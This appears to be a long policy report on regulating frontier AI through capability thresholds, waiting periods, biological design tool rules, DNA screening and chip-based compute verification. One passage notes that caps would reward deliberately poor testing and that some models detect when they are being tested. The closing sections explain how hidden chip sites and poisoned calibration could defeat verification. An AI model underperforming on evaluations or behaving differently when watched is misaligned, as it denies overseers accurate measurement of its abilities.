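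A limit in hours can be more precise than the measurements used to enforce it. If a law had forbidden horizons above 24 hours in March 2026, nobody could have said whether Claude Opus 4.6 was legal. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's horizon. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. It has since added longer ones, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still report that measurement is becoming more difficult.

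People also differ in how fast they work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as those differences would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time. Epoch AI's outside estimates of a company's training compute have about the same average error, but the company can count its own compute, while nobody has an exact figure for a time horizon.

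Time horizons aren't evenly spaced in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A law that set one tier at ten times the horizon of another would therefore allow a small or a large increase in ability, depending on where the lower tier was set.

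A horizon also depends on the kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. The benchmark figures are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may be an artefact, since the benchmark figures are extrapolated from a composite index. But software tasks with a clear right answer still seem to make AI look more capable than it is. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

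A composite index depends less on any one test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 by definition. A cap at 170 would forbid any model that exceeds GPT-5 by more than GPT-5 exceeds Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cap is precise, but it would be hard to explain to a court why 170 is dangerous and 169 is not, because the points don't correspond to anything a model can do.

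The speed-up of AI research is closest to what people fear about self-improving AI, but its size depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR instead estimated the speed-up in progress in ability, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises as about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 and most of the increase probably due to AI. If a law capped the speed-up at four times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have broken it by the first measure but not by the second.

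A regulator would also need access to a company's secrets to check whether it had exceeded a cap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's evaluators saw that evidence, but outsiders who might dispute their estimate of the acceleration can't see it.

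### What happened to ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run that the foundation verified. That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard one.

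The set-up is the software around the model, which can determine what the model sees, what notes it can keep and which tools it can use. A law that capped scores at 80% would have forbidden Astra under one set-up and allowed it under the other. Lawmakers could name the standard set-up, but then anyone who installed the better one would have the ability the law was meant to prevent. If they instead counted the best score anyone achieves, a model might be legal when it goes on sale and illegal three months later because someone unconnected to its developer had written better software for it.

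The test was also useful for only eight months. A limit of 50% would have looked generous in March and would have caught Astra by November under either set-up. Now that a model has scored 100%, the test can't distinguish that model from a much stronger one. The EU's ban on nudifiers took eleven months, which was quick, so a legislature that wrote a particular test into law could expect to find it out of date. An agency could replace tests faster, but 50% on a harder test is a looser limit, so someone would have to work out which score on the new test matched the old limit. Composite indices are designed to do this, but they need enough models to have taken both tests.

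A cap would also make developers want low scores instead of the high ones they normally work hard to get. The easiest way to get a low score is to test a model badly. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies already use capability thresholds, though mostly without numbers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to define the points at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", as Raman and colleagues recount. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published such frameworks, covering help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and AI acting autonomously. That exception for mitigated risks makes the promised thresholds closer to triggers than caps. A company whose model crosses one has to add safeguards, and has to stop only if it can't make them good enough.

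The usual test for weapons is whether a model gives "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the difference between what someone can do with the model and without it. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the internet. Suppose that 4 out of 100 people complete a laboratory task without the model and 8 out of 100 with it. The success rate has doubled, but the increase is only four percentage points and could easily be chance. A bigger trial would settle whether the effect is real, but researchers would still need to decide whether it is meaningful. The task would also have to be a harmless substitute, since researchers cannot let volunteers make a real weapon.

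Raman and colleagues recommend judging whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial" against an appropriate base case, and the choice of base case can decide the answer. If five successive models each raised the success rate by two percentage points, from 4% to 14% overall, each increase would look minimal compared with the previous model, even though the rate had more than tripled. OpenAI's framework avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. But this may overstate the risk a new model adds by counting help that people can already get free elsewhere.

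Scholefield and colleagues, crediting the researcher Luca Righetti, point out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is much easier than guiding an amateur through making a weapon. This suggests using tests to clear models rather than to show that they are dangerous. Even that use is limited, because changing how questions are worded can alter the results considerably, and the UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

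### Compute first, then tests

Some proposals combine the two kinds of measurement, with compute selecting the models and tests deciding what happens to them. The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose works like this:

1. Government AI safety institutes set a threshold for training compute and revise it as needed.
2. Above the threshold, a developer must let the institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings.
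3. Auditors also check the developer's security and how it manages risk.
4. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, governments must make sure that its development pauses.

Models above the compute threshold are examined, and whether they are banned depends on the result. Unlike a plain compute cap, this allows a large harmless model, but a small dangerous one is never examined because it falls below the threshold.

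The draft is unclear about what happens when tests are inconclusive. It says the institutes should be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it orders a pause only if they determine that the model *does* pose one, which puts the burden on the institutes. With current tests, most results could well be inconclusive, so this ambiguity may matter more than where the compute threshold is set.

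The institutes also have no agreed method to follow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts do not agree on what it is. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a system that people use for almost everything.

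Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks that designs of this kind would fail. Companies would submit complicated arguments that their models were safe, auditors would have no principled way to reject them, and development would continue "with a stamp of approval". Westover also compares waiting for a dangerous result to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. The first objection is more serious. A regulator could answer the second by setting the limit well short of the danger, but that margin doesn't help much if nobody can measure how close a model is to the limit.

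### Limits on the speed of development

A law could instead leave capability unlimited and restrict how fast it grows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit. The proposal, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), would bar anyone from using a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

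A waiting period before a new model can help build its successor neither bans a kind of system nor caps its size, and the developer could apparently sell the model during the wait. The main attraction is that evaluators get time to find faults without a regulator first having to prove that the model is dangerous. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum that starts with mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. A waiting period postpones all such uses of the new model, so the regulator also doesn't have to define where the dangerous ones begin.

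Days are easy to count, but judging whether a model's ability is "significantly greater" raises the problem of measuring ability again. The same model might be a large advance on one of the three measures (the time horizon, the index and ARC-AGI-3) and a modest one on another. A company could also release one big improvement as several small ones.

The delay would probably be modest too. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates all rest on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.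 Still, they are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slower progress might provide.

Anthropic has itself promised to wait 14 days as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

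Some critics have suggested stricter limits. Westover's options include a six-month wait. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable at 15%, and independent auditors would check the figures. They roughly estimate that this would gain a year. This is a true cap on an input that auditors can measure, but the auditors would have to decide which experiments make models more capable and which only make them safer, and many do both.

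How long the United States can safely wait depends partly on China. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parrack (2026) is less worried in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an international agreement.

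### The charge of regulatory capture

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion predates the plan. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that Anthropic's earlier call for a pause came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. To sceptics, such warnings look like a way to draw regulators' attention to advanced AI while Anthropic keeps racing to build it.

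The charge has some force against parts of the plan such as compulsory risk assessments and outside evaluators working inside each company, because a large company can bear these costs more easily than a new rival. It fits the waiting period less well. A company whose new model only matches what others already have would presumably not have to wait, so the delay would fall mainly on leaders such as Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and wants companies that obey the federal law to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking protection from regulation would usually ask for federal law to block stricter state laws and limit its liability.

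Capture can also happen after a law passes, if companies win over the people who enforce it. Westover expects this where auditors must judge complicated safety arguments under pressure to let development continue. A fixed waiting period leaves auditors with fewer judgments that companies can influence, although companies could still lobby the agency over how long the wait should be and which models count as significantly better.

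## Biological design tools: a category defined partly by a number

Lawmakers and companies mostly design compute thresholds and capability tests for large general-purpose models. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules, are usually much smaller. Some might still help a skilled person create a more dangerous pathogen. In 2023 the US government therefore set a separate reporting threshold for biological models, at a thousandth of the general one.

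### How the tools differ from chatbots

Biologists write proteins and genes as strings of letters, so developers can train a model on them much as they would on text. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. ProGen generates sequences for new proteins. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, is trained on the genomes of many species. Other tools predict how well a drug will bind to its target or how easily a virus will spread.

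A chatbot that answers biology questions mostly passes on what experts already know, so the usual fear is that it will help novices catch up. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes a different danger, that biological design tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. These tools are currently hard to use without knowing both biology and programming, but that barrier will matter less if general-purpose AI agents can run them for novices. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, examines this combination.

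The tools are also harder to test than chatbots. An evaluator can ask a chatbot for dangerous information that is already known and see whether it refuses. To test a design tool, the evaluator might have to produce a new dangerous design, and could confirm that it worked only by making it. Halstead considers such tests too risky and too expensive. A cap on the measured abilities of these tools would therefore be even harder to enforce than one on chatbots.

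### Why the category is hard to define

Vaccines and toxins are often made of proteins, so a model that designs proteins well is useful for research on both. Predicting which mutations will let a virus escape immunity helps vaccine makers prepare for the next variant, but it could also help someone who wanted the vaccine to fail.

Defining the tools by their task doesn't help much, because researchers often find new tasks for them. They adapted AlphaFold 2, for example, to predict which small changes to human proteins cause disease. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models, found that developers had made 253 by fine-tuning an existing model. Fifty-eight were built on ESM-2, a family of general protein models. A lawmaker would have to decide whether a rule on design tools covers ESM-2 itself or only the versions people adapt for a dangerous purpose.

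Specialists disagree about which systems count as biological design tools. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, includes only "narrow but highly capable" tools. Halstead also includes platforms that automate laboratory experiments, and Epoch AI's survey counts leading chatbots among its general-purpose models. General models increasingly do the same work as specialized tools. In 2025 Google and Yale University trained a version of Gemma, a general language model, on data from single cells, and its output suggested a new approach to treating cancer. A ban on "biological design tools" might miss a model like that. Extending the ban to any model able to do such work could cover chatbots that millions of people use.

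### The trigger at 10^23 FLOP

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 avoided most of these questions by using a number. According to Heim and Koessler, it covered any model trained with more than 10^23 operations "using primarily biological sequence data". Developers of such models had to tell the government about their plans, security and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and nothing comparable seems to have replaced its threshold.

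Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and the Arc Institute trained it on about 9 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 22 times the biological trigger and more than twice the training cap in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. But the order had ended a month before the Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025.

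| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Training data | Did the trigger cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica-120B (2022) | More than 10^23 | Mostly text, some biology | Probably not |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | 6 × 10^23 | Proteins | Yes, by its wording |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 2.2 × 10^24 | DNA | No, the order had ended |

The first two rows rely on Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The order probably had little practical effect on xTrimoPGLM-100B, because Tsinghua University and a Chinese company developed it.

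Galactica is a harder case because of the word "primarily". Halstead listed it among three models that exceeded the compute figure, but Epoch AI thought it was exempt from reporting because most of its training data was not biological. The same reading could exempt a much larger model. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model on 10 trillion tokens, including all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences. If the average sequence has 200 amino acids, and each is one token, the proteins make up 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the data. The model is not "primarily" biological, and it is below the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Yet about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP go into learning from proteins, 14 times the amount that would have made a purely biological model reportable.

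The order also didn't explain how to measure the biological share. If a training set contains 5 trillion letters of DNA and 4 trillion tokens of English, the answer depends on the unit:

| Unit | DNA | English | Primarily biological? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, with one letter of DNA per token | 5 trillion | 4 trillion | Yes |
| Characters, with about four per English token | 5 trillion | 16 trillion | No |

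A better trigger might count only the operations used on biological sequences, whatever their share of the total. The regulator would still have to decide smaller questions, such as whether a scientific paper that prints a gene's sequence counts as sequence data.

The EU's AI Act is no clearer about these tools. Its 10^25 figure applies only to general-purpose models, and Halstead points out that this excludes a tool that only predicts the properties of viruses. The Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their intended use, and developers do not intend these tools for weapons.

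### Whether size predicts danger

The think tanks RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated existing tools by risk in their 2025 Global Risk Index. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, they defined eight kinds of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 examples from 76 countries. They narrowed these to 57 of the most advanced and gave each a composite score based on factors such as its maturity, availability and potential for misuse.

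RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they needed a closer look. The remaining 29 required no immediate action. The researchers rated only tools they had chosen for being advanced, so the Red share, nearly a quarter, can't be applied to biological tools in general. More than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, were open source, and a ban could not recall the copies people already have.

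Epoch AI's survey covers models released since September 2024 and focuses on safeguards. Its researchers searched academic databases, used language models to sort through about 34,000 papers, and reviewed the 72 most notable models by hand. Only 3.2% of the 1,196 models had any documented safeguards against misuse. The share was 95% among leading chatbots and 1.4% among all other models. Universities made most of the models and their research groups rarely have safety teams, which helps explain the difference.

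Neither survey reports whether larger tools are more dangerous, but there is reason to doubt that size is a good guide. Most of the models Epoch AI found have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Training a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the old trigger. Epoch AI also concludes that the main constraint on biological AI is the supply of good data, and that compute may matter even less for misuse.

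Growth in training runs has slowed, which fits that conclusion. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that the compute used for biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year. If that growth had continued from xTrimoPGLM-100B, the largest runs would have passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. In the later survey they were still around 10^24 FLOP.

Compute is some guide to capability, since xTrimoPGLM-100B did better than smaller protein models on most tests. But Epoch AI also found that the top general models of this kind use about ten times as much compute as the top specialised ones, such as AlphaFold. A compute threshold would therefore tend to catch the general models first, even if a specialised tool was better at the dangerous task. It also doesn't account for training data. The Arc Institute left certain viruses and other pathogens out of Evo 2's training data, yet the model's training compute far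 exceeds 10^23 operations. The developer of a small model trained only on pathogens would not have had to report it to the government.

### Functions and access

A lawmaker could ban tools of any size that perform a narrow function, such as predicting which mutations help a pandemic virus evade immunity. RAND mentions this function among those of the Red tools. Such a ban would be much clearer than one on "biological design tools", but it would also prevent vaccine makers from using these predictions. The Biological Weapons Convention deals with this problem by banning purposes, but nobody can tell from a model file what its owner plans to do with it.

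Licensing is a milder option. Halstead suggests that governments may eventually need to approve especially risky tools before anyone publishes them. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed "managed access", in which developers sort their tools by risk and check who wants to use the riskier ones. This would let vaccine researchers continue their work, but it requires the developer to keep control of the model. In Epoch AI's survey, only 3.8% of the models were available solely through an online interface that the developer could monitor or shut off.

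### Controlling pathogen data

If data is the main constraint, restricting the most dangerous data could achieve more than restricting compute. Some researchers have proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels" for information about pathogens, with tighter controls on the types most likely to give a model dangerous abilities. More than 100 scientists endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares a data proposal in *Science* with NTI's plan and treats them as complementary, because the *Science* proposal restricts what developers can train on, while NTI's plan restricts who can use the resulting models.

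Most biologists would probably notice little difference under data controls, because viruses account for only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, and only some of those viruses are known pathogens. A bigger problem is that copies of existing data are already all over the world. Epoch AI notes that even if a developer leaves dangerous data out, anyone who can download the model may be able to restore the missing ability by training it further. Data controls are therefore more promising for experiments that laboratories have not yet done. They also require someone to assign each new dataset to one of five levels, which replaces one difficult category with five.

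### Screening DNA orders

A design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes the physical molecule, so governments can also regulate that step. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, and on 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening these orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and keep records for eight years. New machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse jobs that the screening software has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

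This policy doesn't need a definition of a biological design tool, because suppliers screen an order the same way whether a person, a chatbot or a protein model wrote the sequence. It still combines a number, the 50-nucleotide trigger for screening, with a category, the sequences "of concern" on a list that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain. Both the trigger and the list will need revision as design tools improve. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test the screening software against sequences designed by AI.

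The policy's main weakness is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes several American experts who welcome the policy but find gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT considers some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it omits DNA printers already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money to do the work.

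Congress could extend screening to every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers. A bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would do this, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening. They give up little by supporting it, since other companies would do the screening. The signatures of American DNA manufacturers mean more, although the manufacturers too have a commercial motive, because firms that already screen their orders compete with firms that don't.

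### Scientists' objections

Some researchers think the danger is still too speculative to justify restrictions. A 2025 review by Hooker and others at the AI company Cohere found that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage and often used weak methods, and that existing chatbots and biological tools posed no immediate risk. Halstead, who takes the danger seriously, acknowledges that thousands of people can already make viruses without AI. The question is therefore how much the tools add to the existing risk.

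The best reply is that good evidence is scarce partly because the most convincing experiments would be too dangerous to run. That is a reason for more study, but hardly enough to justify a broad ban. Halstead recommends that governments regularly review the published literature for signs of dangerous abilities, which requires no new experiments. RAND is developing an observatory that would keep its ratings up to date in a similar way.

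Another objection is that restrictions would damage open science. About 46% of the models in Epoch AI's survey share their training data, which lets other groups check the work and improve on it. The argument for restrictions is that a laboratory can't withdraw a published tool that proves dangerous, but can release a withheld one later if it proves harmless. A compromise seems possible, since about half of even the most advanced tools in the risk index needed no immediate action and could presumably stay open.

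Scientists also complain about vague rules. In the summer of 2026 the American government adopted a separate policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the policy's wording would make it harder to know which studies the government would support. Vagueness in the DNA screening policy could also be costly, because a violation can bring up to five years without federal funding and one researcher's mistake can count against a whole university.

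## Checking compliance with bans and with caps

The American policy on DNA orders is fairly easy to check because suppliers sell a physical product and record every sale. A cap on training compute also depends on a physical product, the AI chip. Bans on AI mostly concern software and how people use it, so inspectors have less to look at.

So far, governments have checked very little. Ansari found in April 2026 that compute rules in the European Union and the United States relied on companies' own figures, which no one could independently confirm. Self-reported figures may be enough for a reporting duty, since a company that lies risks a fine and has employees who know the truth. Rival governments that had agreed not to train large models would want stronger evidence.

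### Three tasks for a compute cap

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break a treaty must be under supervision. Inspectors then have three tasks:

- keep the chips they know about within the rules
- track new chips from the factory to a supervised site
- find chips that somebody has hidden

For known chips, inspectors could work inside the data centre, with tamper-proof cameras and sensors on the power supply and network. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring known chips feasible because switching them off always works as a last resort. Barnett points out that governments that distrust the monitoring might have to show each other every workload, or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Disconnecting chips is expensive,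 because the data centre then earns nothing, even from uses that the treaty allows.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories. A lower cap would make theft more worthwhile, since a thousand chips fill only about 125 standard servers, but it would not make the chips harder to track.

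Finding hidden chips would be necessary mainly when a treaty begins, because later chips would already be registered. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be the first task to become impossible as the compute needed for a violation falls.

### What satellites and sales records can find

Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site of this size stands out because it needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but has rows of cooling towers normally found on much larger buildings. By contrast, a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

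The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images. Its software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit may be lower than 10. Intelligence agencies may also detect smaller sites than public researchers can. But the analysis assumed that nobody was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think the larger one would be difficult to hide.

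Electricity records help identify large data centres, which draw steady power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. A hidden site with about 100 chips would draw about 100 kilowatts, so it would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary business customers.

Researchers can also track chip sales. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. It identified the owners of many more chips, 15.7 million. A government can ask these companies where their chips are, but they may not tell the truth.

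That leaves 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips could fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each or a thousand sites of 1,000.

### How quickly a hidden site could break a cap

The time a site needs to reach a cap depends on how many chips it has and how fast they work:

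time = cap ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s in a typical large training run, so 10,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or about 2.9 days

The table applies the same formula to other sites and to the range of caps in treaty proposals.

| Chips | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
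|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

A site with 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to pick out, could therefore break a cap of 10^24 in a month. Breaking a cap of 10^27 within a year would take about 80,000 chips drawing 80 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal. Stricter caps are thus harder to check, and a treaty becomes harder to check each time it lowers its cap to keep up with better algorithms.

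Scher and colleagues deal with this by requiring supervision of any cluster faster than 16 H100 chips. Breaking the cap quickly would take many more chips than that, but satellites could not find a cluster just above the 16-chip threshold. Enforcement would depend on sales records, informants and the honesty of existing chip owners.

These calculations cover only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out the graphics cards in gaming computers, and they do not say what governments should do after finding a violation.

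### Which hardware checks exist

Ansari rates twenty hardware measures by how close they are to use. The measures a treaty would need most, such as a trustworthy counter inside each chip, are generally the least developed.

| Check | What it could show | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | In use for business purposes |
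| On-site inspection | What equipment a building contains | Possible now, but takes many staff |
| Location from signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance | In use by Nvidia; a US bill could require it |
| Current sensor outside the chip | Whether the chip is doing undeclared work | Tested on one chip |
| Repeating parts of a training run | That a developer described the run truthfully | Research |
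| Tamper-resistant counter on the chip | Total operations performed | Research |
| Approval of each large run by several governments' digital keys | That all of them agreed to it | No prototype |

Location checks are the most advanced of the new methods. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, roughly 0.5% of the world total given above. Nvidia also visits customers to check that products are still where they should be. This is a real check on customers, but Nvidia makes money by selling to them, so a treaty would need someone more independent to do the checking.

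According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server data and communication delays. The delay limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply to a coded question arrives within four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be nearby on a slow network. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million over several years.

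The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require checks on exported chips. It would accept inspections, statements from companies or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could of course track its chips. Nvidia's November announcement makes the industry's doubts hard to take seriously, at least for location software.

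The options differ greatly in strength. A company's statement about its own chips provides little verification. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version of the act a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" audits that need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can bring smuggled chips back for the day, or move incriminating equipment out. The objection is sound, and Congress could meet it by adding a few words to require random or short-notice audits.

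The bill is likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed it and related measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last one needed to include them. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China rather than to cap training, and knowing a chip's location does not reveal what it computes.

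### Telling what a chip is doing

A sensor on a chip's power supply may help with that. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped one to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, which meant running a finished model or sitting idle. Software learned these patterns and raised an alarm at anything different. On the test day, Kimpson alternated permitted work with short bursts of training. The software detected all 188 bursts that counted towards the result, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

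Earlier researchers had instead trained software on examples of forbidden work. According to Kimpson, one such system was 98% accurate in ordinary conditions but detected only 43% of training that was disguised in a way its examples didn't cover. Software that learns only the permitted patterns doesn't need examples of every disguise.

The system does need to learn from a recording that contains no hidden training. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm's sensitivity made it miss one kind of hidden training completely. An operator who secretly trained a model for a minute and a half while inspectors made their recording could therefore defeat the system, with no sign afterwards that it had failed. To prevent this, the inspectors would need to control the chip while they recorded.

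False alarms could also be a problem at scale. One every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Since large training runs use many chips, inspectors might safely ignore an alarm from only one. Nobody has tested this yet. The experiment also used a model with only 168 million parameters.

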